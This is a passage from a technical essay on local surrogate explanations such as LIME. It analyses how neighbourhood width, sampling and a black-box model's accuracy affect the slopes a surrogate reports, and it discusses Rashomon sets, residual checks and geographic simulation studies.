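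LIME gives up much of this advantage by sampling broadly and then reweighting. To see how much, suppose queries have weights wᵢ and their outputs vary independently with the same variance. Their weighted average is as precise as a simple average of

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

outputs, which is about n·E[w]²/E[w²] for large n. For standard normal queries around x₀, a Gaussian integral gives the mean weight as (ν²/(ν² + 1))^(d/2). Squaring the weight is the same as replacing ν² with ν²/2, so the mean squared weight is (ν²/(ν² + 2))^(d/2). Together these give

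n_eff ≈ n [ν²(ν² + 2)/(ν² + 1)²]^(d/2)

At ν = 0.5 the bracket equals 0.36, so n_eff is n × 0.6ᵈ. If the queries centre on the training mean instead of x₀, as they do by default in LIME, n_eff falls further. The last column of the table is for an x₀ one standard deviation from the mean in every input.

| Inputs | Worth of 5,000 queries centred on x₀ | Worth when x₀ is off-centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,800 | 884 |
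| 5 | 389 | 66 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.2 | far below 0.1 |

A real sample's effective size can't be less than one query, so values below one mean that the large-sample formula has broken down and that a single query usually carries most of the weight. The loss matters more the further f̂ is from linear, because a handful of queries determines the slopes of an exactly linear f̂ whatever their weights. *GLIME* (2023) proves a similar result for the version of LIME that switches words or image patches on and off, where weighting queries after sampling them can require exponentially more queries than drawing them directly from the weighted distribution.

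The default width is large enough to avoid this collapse. With ten inputs and queries centred on x₀, 5,000 queries have an effective sample size of about 4,460, but a query two standard deviations from x₀ in one input still has a weight of 0.70.

### Experiments with narrower and better-placed queries

Narrowing LIME's width can reduce every coefficient to zero. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, found this for one wine when they explained a random forest's predictions on a 13-input dataset, with the bins switched off and a width of 0.1. Almost all the weight fell on x₀ itself, which LIME includes among its queries with a weight of one. By the formula above, the expected total weight of 5,000 other queries is less than a billionth. LIME's default fit also includes a ridge penalty, which probably explains why the coefficients were exactly zero, since it pulls the slopes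 to zero when the queries carry so little weight.

The same penalty explains an apparent contradiction in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. Garreau and von Luxburg write that the coefficients vanish as the width shrinks, and this happens in their experiments, which include the penalty. But their formula for a linear f̂ omits the penalty and does not depend on the width, so in that case the coefficients can't vanish unless the penalty is included.

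S-LIME draws its queries from a distribution whose spread is the width, and weights them equally. As the spread shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient of f̂. Gaudel and colleagues tested S-LIME and LIME on models whose relevant inputs they knew. For each method, they used the width with the highest average R², the share of the variation in f̂'s outputs that the surrogate reproduces. For a logistic regression on Compas, a dataset about reoffending, S-LIME found an average of 100% of the relevant inputs and LIME found 52%. The two methods did about equally well for decision trees. A tree's output is constant between its splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a very narrow surrogate correctly returns zeros, which don't show which inputs are relevant.

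Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, moved the centre of the sample. They trained a random forest to separate two interlocking half-moons of points. LIME produced similar boundary lines for cases in quite different places, and these lines followed the overall shape of the forest's boundary. This fits the calculation above, in which the default width with two standardised inputs puts the centre of the neighbourhood about halfway between the case being explained and the mean.

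Their alternative searches outwards from x₀ for the nearest point that the classifier assigns to the other class, then samples evenly around that point. They measured fidelity by how well the surrogate ranked the classifier's decisions close to x₀, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Fidelity rose from 0.86 with LIME to 0.96 on breast-cancer data, and from 0.67 to 0.85 on credit data. Tuning LIME's width for each dataset raised it only to 0.87 and 0.70. The improvement comes partly from the fact that their surrogate describes the nearest decision boundary rather than the slope of f̂ at x₀. Describing the boundary helps an applicant who wants to know what separates a refusal from an approval.

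*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) draws queries directly from a ball around x₀ and fits a spline of joined linear pieces instead of a plane. Over five datasets, three classifiers and six widths, the spline's typical error in reproducing f̂ was 32% lower on average than that of LEMON, an earlier method that samples in the same way but fits a plane. LEMON's error was 47% below LIME's, so direct sampling accounts for most of the 65% reduction from LIME to the spline.

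The spline fits better, but its coefficients are harder to interpret. Shrestha and colleagues measure an input's contribution by adding up the coefficients of all the pieces that involve it. A piece that is flat at x₀ still counts towards this total, so the total is generally not the slope of f̂ at x₀ or an average of the slopes of f̂.

When an analyst can make only a few queries, they can also plan where to put them. Stadler and colleagues use D-optimal design, which places queries to minimise the determinant of the coefficients' error matrix. With one input, this puts the queries at two points, one on each side of x₀. Because repeating a query to f̂ gives no new information, they scatter the queries slightly around those points. They compared this method with ordinary LIME at 11 points on a one-dimensional curve, using ten queries per run and 100 runs per point. Their method had a lower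 average weighted error at ten of the points and a higher one at the other, which lies at the edge of the range. The method takes the width as given, and they found the default much too wide for this curve.

### Why held-out outcomes cannot choose the width

In local regression, every width gives an estimate of the same quantity, m(x₀), and cross-validation is used to find the width with the smallest error. For a surrogate that samples around x₀, each width defines a different quantity, the average gradient of f̂ over a region of that size, so surrogates with different widths can give different answers that are all correct. The width is part of the question being asked about the model, because it sets the range of inputs over which someone wants to know how f̂ responds.

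Suppose the valuation firm's model adds $1,400 per square metre, plus a faulty jump of $20,000 at 190 square metres that buyers don't pay. If an analyst chose the surrogate's width by how well it predicted held-out sales, a surrogate wide enough to smooth out the jump would tend to do better than one that reproduced it. The chosen width would then depend on how much smoothing improves f̂ as a predictor of prices. This criterion is sensible if the surrogate is meant to estimate m, but wrong for an owner who suspects a fault in the model, because it favours a surrogate that smooths out the fault.

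### Whether fidelity can choose it

Users can instead choose the width by fidelity, and Gaudel and colleagues make a good case for measuring it with R². On time-series data, R² peaked at about the same width at which the surrogate best identified the parts of the series that the model used. For three cases given to one neural network, the best widths were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, so a single default could hardly have suited them all. This evidence supports R² as a guide to which inputs matter to f̂, but it doesn't show that the slope at the chosen width covers the range of inputs the user cares about.

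For a smooth f̂, a plane's error shrinks with the square of the neighbourhood's width, so minimising the error leads to an ever narrower neighbourhood. Maximising R² generally has the same effect if the gradient at x₀ isn't zero. In the Elmhurst example, a surrogate fitted within a square metre or so of 186 square metres has a slope of $1,400 per square metre and almost perfect fidelity. If the owner believes the surveyor missed ten square metres, the slope predicts that correcting the area would add $14,000 to the valuation. The model would add $34,000, because the correction takes the house past the jump. Here it would be better to enter 196 square metres into the model than to use any surrogate.

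*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this problem. For any smooth function and any finite random sample of points, a second function can match the first at every sampled point and have any gradient at x₀. A gradient alone therefore gives no information about f̂ at any fixed distance from x₀. *Understanding surrogate explanations* objects on practical grounds that an accurate surrogate for a very small region is probably not much use, and treats the size of the region as an aim in its own right.

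Choosing the width with the lowest error doesn't always give a narrow neighbourhood either. For a naive Bayes classifier on liver-disease data, Shrestha and colleagues report that LEMON's error was 0.026 at a width of 0.1, 0.295 at 0.3 and 0.003 at 4.0, the widest of the six widths. The error at 4.0 is probably so low because the classifier gives nearly the same probability across most of that neighbourhood.

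Measuring fidelity also requires choosing a region. Laugel and colleagues had to choose a radius for their evaluation, and LIME scored worse at small radii than at large ones. If the evaluation region changes with the width, the scores for different widths measure performance on different tasks. If the region stays fixed, the surrogate trained on that region fits best, so the analyst has already chosen the neighbourhood by fixing the region. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that fidelity in one neighbourhood can't guarantee fidelity in all of them. However well a surrogate fits near x₀, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least as big as the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate of its type could achieve over the whole input space.

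Some methods add a second criterion. OptiLIME, which Visani, Bagli and Chesani proposed in 2020, looks for the width that best balances fidelity and stability across runs. But stability depends on how many queries the analyst makes, so making more queries could change the chosen width even if f̂ and the user's question stayed the same. *BayLIME* (2020) states that there is no effective way to find the best setting. It uses trial and error, including cross-validation, only to set outer limits on the widths worth considering.

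Fidelity is more useful when the question determines the region. An owner who disputes a measurement by up to ten square metres can sample floor areas from 176 to 196 and check how far a straight line deviates from f̂ there. If it is off by thousands of dollars, a single slope is a poor summary over that range, and a plot of f̂'s outputs would show more. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat the sampling distribution as the method's definition of a local neighbourhood, and recommend that studies report such assumptions with their results. For a surrogate, that means reporting at least the sampling distribution, the width and any bins, along with the coefficients at a few neighbouring widths.

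## What the black box's accuracy implies for the surrogate

With enough queries, a surrogate can describe f̂ as precisely as needed, but whether it also describes m depends on the error in f̂. High predictive accuracy does not guarantee that the surrogate's coefficients describe m, because accuracy depends on the values of f̂ and the coefficients are slopes. A function can stay close to m everywhere and still have the wrong slope at most points.

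### The error identity

Let e(x) = f̂(x) − m(x) be the black box's error at x. The least-squares solution (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ZᵀWr is linear in the responses r. Keep the inputs and weights fixed, fit once to the outputs of f̂ and once to the values of m, and subtract:

coefficients for f̂ − coefficients for m = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ZᵀWe

On the right, e is the column of errors at those inputs. The surrogate's slope therefore equals the slope of the same fit to m plus the slope of a weighted line through the errors, called the "error slope" here. A valuation model that overprices every house by $20,000 has an error slope of zero, so its surrogate's slopes are correct. If a much more accurate model's errors rise from negative to positive as floor area grows, its surrogate's slope for floor area will be too high.

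The responses in local regression are m plus noise, so its slope is likewise the slope of the fit to m plus the slope of a weighted line through the noise. If the surrogate and the local regression use the same inputs and weights, they share the bias from the curvature of m. In the five-house example, the $1,000 difference between their slopes is the noise's slope minus the error slope.

The identity holds for any fit that is linear in the responses, including LIME with bins or a ridge penalty. It fails if the lasso picks different inputs for f̂ than it would for m. It also requires m to be defined at every input, including generated ones. A model's accuracy on real sales may not be evidence about its error at generated inputs.

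### How far a small error can tilt the line

Take one input, with queries spread evenly over [x − h, x + h] and equal weights. The least-squares slope of a function g is then

(3/(2h³)) ∫ t g(x + t) dt, with t running from −h to h

This formula is older than machine learning. Lanczos derived it by least squares to estimate derivatives, according to *Differentiation by integration using orthogonal polynomials, a survey* (2011). *Differentiation by integration with Jacobi polynomials* (2010) states that for a smooth function the formula equals the derivative plus an error of order h², and that a small error in the data can cause a large error in the derivative.

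Suppose the black box's error is never larger than ε in the neighbourhood, where ε is a fixed bound and not one of the noise terms εᵢ. Putting e in place of g, the integral is largest when the error is −ε everywhere to the left of x and +ε everywhere to the right. It then equals εh², so

|error slope| ≤ 1.5 ε/h

Halving the width doubles the largest possible error in the surrogate's slope. If a valuation model is always within $5,000 of m, the slope can be off by up to $250 per square metre at h = 30 square metres, and by up to $7,500 per square metre at h = 1 square metre.

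In the same fit, the error in the height at x, unlike the error in the slope, can't exceed ε however narrow the neighbourhood is, because it is the average of e over the neighbourhood. LIME's default coefficients for bins are also safer than slopes in this respect. Each is a difference between two average outputs, so without the penalty it is within 2ε of the coefficient that the same procedure would give for m, provided the bound ε holds at all the generated inputs.

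### An accurate model with the wrong slope

Let m(x) = x, with x spread evenly over [0, 1] and outcome noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true slope is 1 everywhere. Suppose training produced

f̂(x) = x + 0.05 sin(40x)

The outcomes have a variance of 1/12 + 0.01, or about 0.0933. A model equal to m would have a mean squared error of 0.01 on new cases and an R² of about 0.89. The ripple adds about 0.0013 to the mean squared error, which lowers R² to about 0.88. An analyst who doesn't know how much noise there is would have no reason to suspect a fault.

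The slope of f̂ is 1 + 2 cos(40x), which ranges from −1 to 3. At x = 7π/40, or about 0.55, it is −1. A surrogate with evenly spread queries has the slope

1 − (0.15/h³) [sin(40h)/1600 − h cos(40h)/40]

The table compares it with local regression on 500 observed cases. About 1,000h of them fall in the neighbourhood, so the standard error of the local regression slope is roughly 0.1 × √(3/(1000h³)). Local regression has no bias here because m is a straight line.

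| Width h | Largest possible slope error, 1.5ε/h | Surrogate's slope (truth: 1) | Standard error of local regression slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.5 | −0.97 | 5.5 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | −0.31 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.975 | 0.06 |

At h = 0.01 the neighbourhood covers a small part of one wave, so the surrogate returns the wave's slope. At h = 0.2 it covers about two and a half waves, whose rises and falls nearly cancel.

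The usual checks on a surrogate don't reveal this error, although their results are correct for questions about the model itself. A straight line reproduces f̂ with an R² above 0.999 at h = 0.01, against about 0.91 at h = 0.2, so choosing the width by fidelity would select the one at which the slope has the wrong sign. A standard error calculated from 5,000 queries at the narrower width would be about 0.0002, although the slope is off by 1.97.

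At h = 0.01, with about ten cases in the neighbourhood, local regression has a typical error of 5.5, nearly three times the surrogate's. But its 95% interval extends about 11 either side of the estimate, so the analyst can see that the data hardly constrain the slope at this h. Local regression is clearly closer to the truth at h = 0.05, the two are about equal at h = 0.1, and the surrogate is closer at h = 0.2.

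Methods that adapt the width to the noise would not help the surrogate. In *PDE Identification Using Noise Adaptive Differentiation in Strong Form (S-IDENT)*, He and Kang (2026) estimate derivatives from noisy measurements by fitting local polynomials. Their procedure estimates the noise from how much each measurement differs from its two neighbours, then sets the window. In one example with a third derivative, the window grew from 39 points without noise to 61 points at 5% noise. Finely spaced outputs of f̂ barely differ from their neighbours because the ripple is smooth, so the procedure would estimate almost no noise and set a narrow window.

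### When the error is smooth

A small error can have a steep slope only if it bends sharply, since otherwise it would soon stop being small. Suppose |e| ≤ ε and the second derivative of e is at most M in size, within a distance s on either side of x. Expanding e(x + s) and e(x − s) around x and subtracting gives

|e′(x)| ≤ ε/s + Ms/2

The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2ε/M), where it equals √(2εM). The resulting bound is the simplest case of the Landau–Kolmogorov inequality, which bounds a function's derivatives using the size of the function and the size of a higher derivative.

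Suppose that, within 32 square metres on either side of the Elmhurst house's size, the model's error is at most $5,000 and the slope of that error changes by at most $10 for each extra square metre. The slope of f̂ at the house is then within √(2 × 5,000 × 10), or about $316 per square metre, of the true slope. If a model is accurate and its error is smooth, even a very narrow surrogate therefore has a nearly correct slope.

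The size of M matters more than whether f̂ is smooth. The sine model has derivatives of every order, but the second derivative of its error reaches 80, so the inequality guarantees only that its slope is within 2.8 of the true slope. An analyst can measure the curvature of f̂ by querying it, but has to rely on an assumption or knowledge of the subject for the curvature of m.

Ramm proves in *An essay on some problems of approximation theory* that some such assumption is necessary. If an analyst has only an approximation that is within ε of a function everywhere and a bound on the function's slope, no procedure can guarantee that the error in its slope estimate shrinks to zero as ε does. The proof constructs two functions that are both within ε of the same approximation but have opposite slopes at one point. If the analyst also knows that the function's second derivative is at most M, the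 smallest error bound that any procedure can guarantee is √(2εM). To achieve this bound at a point x, the analyst can take the approximation's values at a distance √(2ε/M) on either side of x and divide their difference by the distance between the two points.

Ramm's result doesn't require the approximation to be smooth. So if m has limited curvature, an analyst can recover its slope from a jagged f̂, such as a random forest whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, by widening the neighbourhood. For evenly spread queries, the black box's error adds at most 1.5ε/h to the error in the slope, and the curvature of m adds at most 3Mh/8. The sum of these bounds is smallest at h = 2√(ε/M), where it equals 1.5√(εM), about 6% above Ramm's limit. With ε = $5,000 and M = $10, h is about 45 square metres and the slope error is at most about $335 per square metre. This reason for using a wide neighbourhood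 applies when the surrogate is meant to answer the data question, but not the model question.

For some kinds of model, slopes provably improve as training data accumulate. One is kernel ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of smooth curves, one for each training case, with a penalty on roughness. *On the Estimation of Derivatives Using Plug-in KRR Estimators* (Liu and Li, 2020) differentiates the fitted function directly, which gives the slope that a surrogate would approach as its width shrank to zero. The paper proves that, with one input, these derivatives converge at the best possible rate apart from a logarithmic factor. The same penalty works for heights and for every order of derivative, whereas local regression needs different widths for heights and slopes.

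They also simulated each of two curves 100 times, with 500 cases per simulation. In estimating the slope of each curve, one of their two versions of kernel ridge regression had the lowest median error, and both versions had lower median error than local quadratic regression. Cross-validation chose the width for the local regression, which puts it at a disadvantage in estimating slopes. Still, this is direct evidence that differentiating a smooth black box can work better than ordinary local regression, at least with one input.

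Deep networks need more restrictive conditions. Wu and Li (2024), in *Sparse deep neural networks for nonparametric estimation in high-dimensional sparse regression*, assume that the true function is itself a network of the kind they fit, limit the total size of the weights and use a smooth activation function. This rules out the common ReLU activation, which gives the fitted function kinks. Their bound on the squared error falls like n^(−1/2) for heights and n^(−1/4) for slopes, so halving it takes four times as many cases for heights and sixteen times as many for slopes. The inequality above would lead us to expect the slower rate for slopes, since it makes the squared slope error proportional to the height error, not to its square.

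### From average accuracy to local accuracy

These guarantees use the largest error near x₀, but analysts usually know only an average error over all held-out cases, which also includes noise. If sale prices vary around m by $15,000, a model whose own typical error is $5,000 will miss held-out prices by about √(15,000² + 5,000²), or $15,800. The model's own error adds only $800 to the measured error.

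The model's average error can also be much smaller than its error in one neighbourhood. If a neighbourhood holds 1% of the sales and the model is perfect everywhere else, a typical (root mean square) error of $5,000 overall means a typical error of $50,000 inside that neighbourhood. By an argument similar to the one above, a typical error of ε in the neighbourhood allows an error slope of up to √3 ε/h. At h = 30 square metres, this limit is about $290 per square metre if the error is spread evenly over the market and about $2,900 per square metre if it is all near x₀.

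*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) describes a network trained on Californian housing data from the middle 80% of districts by income, then tested there and on both tails. Its typical error was 0.52 in the middle, 0.55 in the lowest-income tenth and 0.93 in the highest-income tenth. A linear surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle and the top tenth, so it did not reveal the network's much lower accuracy in the top tenth. The network had to extrapolate to the tails, and a surrogate that draws floor area and bedrooms independently often makes f̂ extrapolate too.

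In another of Eshbaugh's experiments, on medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate for a whole network had a fidelity of 0.92 but an R² of only 0.67 on the real costs. A linear regression on the costs had an R² of 0.78, and the network had 0.87. The regression predictably beat the surrogate, because among linear models the one fitted to the outcomes has the lowest squared error on them. But the 0.11 gap between them is surprisingly large. If Eshbaugh had fitted and scored all three models on the same cases, the error identity would imply that a linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. That is implausible for medical costs, so some of the gap probably comes from how the models were trained or scored.

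When the outcome is a yes or no, m(x) is the probability of a yes, and accuracy usually means the share of correct labels. Accuracy in this sense is an even weaker guide to slopes. If an applicant's true chance of repaying a loan rises from 0.6 to 0.9 with income, a model that predicts 0.95 for everyone gives every applicant the more likely label, but its slope is zero. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that two classifiers can assign identical labels everywhere and have entirely different gradients except close to the boundary between the classes. To construct such a classifier, they shift an unrelated function up or down in each region until its sign matches the label. For a similar reason, *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) distinguishes raising a classifier's accuracy from improving its estimates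 of the true probabilities.

### Equally accurate models with different slopes

Even if f̂ is as accurate as any available model, its slopes may not be the best available. For example, the models x + 0.05 sin(40x) and x − 0.05 sin(40x) have exactly the same expected accuracy, but their surrogates can have very different slopes. At x = 7π/40, the slopes are −0.97 and 2.97 when h = 0.01, and 0.975 and 1.025 when h = 0.2.

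The Rashomon set contains all models whose predictive accuracy is within a small tolerance of the best. Breiman (2001) introduced the idea in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* as the "Rashomon Effect", after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same incident. Choosing 5 variables out of 30 for a linear regression allows about 140,000 combinations, and often many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on data with three inputs, changing only the random starting weights. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data.

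Noise makes the problem worse. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) cites proofs, for specific cases, that noisy processes tend to produce large Rashomon sets. Correlated inputs also make it worse. If every house had the Elmhurst house's 62 square metres per bedroom, a model with a rate of $1,400 per square metre would give the same prices as one with rates of $700 per square metre and $43,400 per bedroom. Held-out sales couldn't distinguish the two models, yet their local slopes for floor area differ by a factor of two. Their predictions differ only for houses with other ratios, which the data don't contain but LIME generates. A local regression on such sales would at least reveal the ambiguity, through very large standard errors or a failure to fit.

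Differences of this kind occur in practice. Black and colleagues found that networks of similar accuracy on German credit data shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important inputs. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, took the ten best models for each of 81 simulated datasets and ranked the inputs with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs. In one dataset, an input ranked first in one model and eleventh of 20 in another, but across all the datasets the rankings varied on average by only about 10% of the number of inputs.

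An analyst with access to several good models can look for results on which they agree. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) does this with kernel models of Compas, the reoffending data, to explain why two men received different scores. Being Black raised one man's score in the best-fitting model but lowered it in others that fitted only slightly worse. Being 22 raised his score in every model that fitted about this well. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), researchers can now enumerate or represent the whole set of such models, called the Rashomon set, for decision trees and generalised linear models, but an analyst who can only query one firm's model has no such set to examine.

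Breiman suggested averaging many models. Averaging the two sine models gives m exactly. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) objects that the same problem may recur with averages, because many different averages may also fit the data well. Averaging removes errors that differ between models, but not errors that they share, such as the tendency of heavily regularised models to flatten steep slopes. Agreement among the models wouldn't expose a shared error either.

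### Models that reproduce their training outcomes

Some models, including large networks and nearest-neighbour methods, can reproduce their training outcomes exactly, so that f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training case. A surrogate fitted to the model's outputs at those inputs then has the same responses as local regression on the observed data. If the weights are also the same, the coefficients are identical, including the effect of noise in the outcomes, and the surrogate adds nothing to the regression. This applies to any surrogate fitted on real cases, such as MAPLE when used as an explainer, if those cases are the training cases. An analyst who treated the outputs as free of noise would badly understate the uncertainty in the coefficients.

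Querying such a model between the training inputs can be worse. Suppose a model joins 500 evenly spaced outcomes with straight lines, in the setting where m(x) = x and the noise is 0.1. Its R² on new cases would still be about 0.82. But a surrogate narrow enough to fit between two neighbouring cases would return the slope of the line joining them, which has a standard deviation of about 71 around the true value of 1.

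Many models don't fit their training outcomes exactly but still fit them more closely than new ones, so their outputs at the training inputs contain part of the training noise. Dao, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference*, analyse this effect in knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". They construct a problem in which the teacher predicts new cases well, but a student trained on the teacher's outputs at the training inputs has an error that doesn't shrink with more data. Fitting the surrogate at real cases outside f̂'s training data avoids this particular problem.

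### When the black box is the better smoother

A local surrogate is like a student model in distillation, trained on one neighbourhood with the black box as its teacher. The theory of distillation explains why it can do better than a local model fitted to the observed outcomes. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) recounts that a student's training objective has lower variance when it learns from the true class probabilities than when it learns from the labels. In practice, the teacher only estimates those probabilities. Dao and colleagues bound the student's squared error by a term for the complexity of the two models plus a term for the teacher's squared error against the true probabilities. They also show that, in the worst case, the student inherits the error of a teacher that has learned too little. These results apply to the student's predictions and not to its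 slopes.

With the same inputs and weights, the error identity implies that the surrogate's slope is closer than local regression's to the slope of the fit to m whenever the error slope is smaller in absolute value than the slope of the noise. This is likely when few outcomes lie near x₀ but f̂ has learned from many cases further away. If the sine example had 50 cases instead of 500, the standard errors in the table would be about 3.2 times as large. The surrogate would then be closer than local regression typically is at h = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and at h = 0.01 there would usually be too few cases to fit a line.

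Cases further away help only if f̂ has captured a structure that connects them to x₀. Wu and Li cite results showing that suitably designed networks can reach convergence rates that don't depend on the number of inputs, if m is built from simpler functions in certain ways. Local regression can't use such a structure, because it ignores distant cases. Deep networks can also benefit from correlated inputs. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026) prove in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* that when the inputs lie on a surface of lower dimension, a deep network's rate depends on the dimension of that surface. Local regression gains from such surfaces too, so this advantage is less specific to networks.

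### Checking the slope with residuals

An analyst who has both query access and some outcomes can test whether f̂ has the wrong slope near x₀:

1. Take observed cases on which nobody trained f̂.
2. Compute the residual y − f̂(x) for each.
3. Run a local regression of the residuals on the inputs, centred on x₀.
4. Compare its slope with its standard error.

Each residual is noise minus the model's error, so the expected slope of the residuals is the negative of the error's slope. A slope well above zero indicates that f̂ rises too slowly in this region. The residuals must come from cases the model was not trained on, because a model that reproduces its training outcomes has training residuals of zero whatever its slopes are.

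If the inputs and weights match the surrogate's, the residual slope equals the local regression slope minus the surrogate's slope. It can be more informative than this difference when f̂ has captured most of the curvature in m. The bias then comes from the curvature of e rather than m, so the analyst can use a wider neighbourhood with more cases. Estimators that combine outcomes and model outputs rely on the same idea.

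The check can still miss an error much narrower than the neighbourhood. With 500 new cases in the sine example, the expected residual slope at h = 0.05 is 1.31, or 2.7 standard errors, and the analyst would probably notice it. At h = 0.2, the ripple nearly cancels out and the expected slope is 0.4 standard errors. At h = 0.01, the expected slope is 1.97, but this is also only 0.4 standard errors, and the analyst would need about 30,000 new cases for an 80% chance of detecting it.

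A nonzero residual slope is harder to detect when there are more inputs, because the check is itself a local regression and needs as many neighbours as any other. Breiman similarly complained that goodness-of-fit tests in general have so little power beyond a few dimensions that many different models pass them. A residual slope near zero is therefore reassuring only if its interval is narrow.

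## Simulations in which the true effects are known

In a simulation, the researcher chooses m, generates outcomes from it and compares each method's slopes with the true ones, which are unknown in real data. Many such simulations come from geography, where researchers have fitted local regressions to spatial data since the 1990s and now also explain black boxes trained on the same data.

### Local regression on a map

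Geographically weighted regression (GWR) is a form of local regression in which only the two map coordinates define the neighbourhood. For case i at position (uᵢ, vᵢ), it assumes

yᵢ = β₀(uᵢ, vᵢ) + Σₖ βₖ(uᵢ, vᵢ)xᵢₖ + εᵢ

and estimates the coefficients at each position by weighted least squares, with weights that fall with distance on the map. The effect of an input may change from place to place, but at any one place it has to be a straight line. For the house in Elmhurst, a flat of 60 square metres next door gets as much weight as a house next door of the same size. If the price curve bends, the GWR coefficient for floor area is roughly its average slope over all the sizes sold nearby, which may differ from its slope at 186 square metres.

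GWR uses one width for all inputs, while multiscale GWR (MGWR) gives each input its own. This allows one effect to be constant across the whole map while another varies quickly (*Exploring Spatial Context*, 2024). MGWR finds the coefficients by backfitting (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *GWRBoost*, 2022), which re-estimates one input's coefficients at a time, holding the others at their latest values, until the estimates barely change.

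### Shapley values and slopes

Geographers have mostly explained their black boxes with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide one prediction among the inputs. The calculation starts from a background case and replaces its inputs one at a time with those of the case being explained. An input's Shapley value is the change in f̂'s output when that input is replaced, averaged over all orders of replacement and all background cases. SHAP is the usual software for this.

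When f̂ is linear, the Shapley value of an input is its slope times its distance from the average. If a model adds $1,400 per square metre and the average house has 146 square metres, floor area contributes $56,000 to the prediction for a house of 186 square metres and −$28,000 for one of 126, although the slope is the same for both. Li (2025), in *Explainable AI in Spatial Analysis*, therefore warns against reading a map of Shapley values as a map of coefficients. A Shapley value can be positive when the slope is negative, if the input is below average.

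*GeoShapley* (Li, 2023) adapts Shapley values to treat the coordinates as a single input. It splits each prediction into a base value, the contribution of location, a contribution from each other input that is the same everywhere, and the interaction of each of those inputs with location. Adding the last two for one input and dividing by the difference between that input's value and its average gives a slope comparable to a GWR coefficient.

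### Five known effects on a grid

Li tested the method on a 50 by 50 grid with 2,500 cases. The true function had five parts: an effect of location alone, two inputs whose slopes varied across the grid in different directions and averaged 3, one input with a constant slope of 2, and one with a U-shaped effect, x². The inputs were spread evenly from −2 to 2, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1.

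Li first applied GeoShapley to the true function, and the recovered effects matched the true ones. When the true function serves as the model, any error comes from the explanation method, and any additional error with a trained model comes from the model. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses the same design.

Li then trained the models on three quarters of the noisy data and tested them on the rest. MGWR's software could not predict new cases, so its R² was calculated on the same data used to fit the model. A perfect model would have an R² of 0.975.

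| Model | R² | Varying slopes | U-shaped effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.757 | Missed | Missed |
| Random forest | 0.906 | Partly recovered, noisy | Partly recovered, noisy |
| MGWR | 0.943 (in-sample) | Recovered, less accurately | Missed |
| XGBoost | 0.964 | Recovered | Recovered |
| Neural network | 0.971 | Recovered almost exactly | Recovered almost exactly |

XGBoost adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Two other smooth models, a support vector machine and a Gaussian process, did about as well as the neural network. The judgements about the effects are based on maps and plots, so we can't tell from the results how large the slope errors were.

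MGWR could not have found the U-shape, because the best straight line through x² between −2 and 2 is flat. The curve stays in the residuals and acts like extra noise, adding a variance of 1.42 to the true noise variance of 1. The outcomes' total variance is about 40, so a method that captured everything except the curve would have an R² of about 0.94, almost exactly MGWR's figure. The extra noise also makes the standard errors of the other slopes about 1.6 times as large, which may be why Li found that missing the curve seemed to harm the varying slopes too. An analyst who plotted MGWR's residuals against x would see the U and could add x² as another predictor.

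The neural network's success is consistent with the bound on slope errors in the previous section. Its R² is 0.004 below the ceiling, which puts its typical error at about 0.4. The slope of a line fitted across the full range of one input can then be off by at most about 0.35, compared with an average slope of 3. The same calculation gives a bound of 1.4 for the random forest.

*Can Moran Eigenvectors Improve Machine Learning of Spatial Data?* (Li and Peng, 2025) made the task harder by giving one input both a varying slope and a U-shaped effect. It used another grid of 2,500 cases and a map of 3,109 US counties. On the county map, TabNet (a neural network for tables) reached an R² of 0.948 on held-out cases and XGBoost reached 0.929, and both reproduced the varying slopes and the U shape. The random forest reached 0.842, and its slopes varied too little from place to place, especially where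 the true slope changed quickly. A linear spatial model again failed to reproduce the U shape.

Flattened slopes of this kind are easy to overlook when success is measured by correlation, because estimates that are all half the true slopes still have a correlation of 1 with them. Kiv (2026), in *Do Location Encoders Capture Spatial Effects?*, measured both correlation and flattening. The simulations used 10,000 points around the globe and gave neural networks each point's location either as plain coordinates or in one of eleven encoded forms. For the coefficient that was harder to recover, the estimated slopes had a correlation of 0.92 or more with the true ones in nearly every version. Yet in a variant of the simulations with a squared term for the other input, the three best versions recovered 93–96% of the true variation in this slope, and the others only 76–87%. The squared term also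 lowered the correlation for the other input's slope by 0.02 to 0.07.

### A smaller grid with sharper curves

*An ensemble framework for explainable geospatial machine learning models* (Liu, 2024) used 900 simulated cases on a 30 by 30 grid. The four inputs came from standard normal distributions. Each input's coefficient β varied over the map in a different pattern: a straight gradient, a circle, a cosine wave and a set of clusters. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5.

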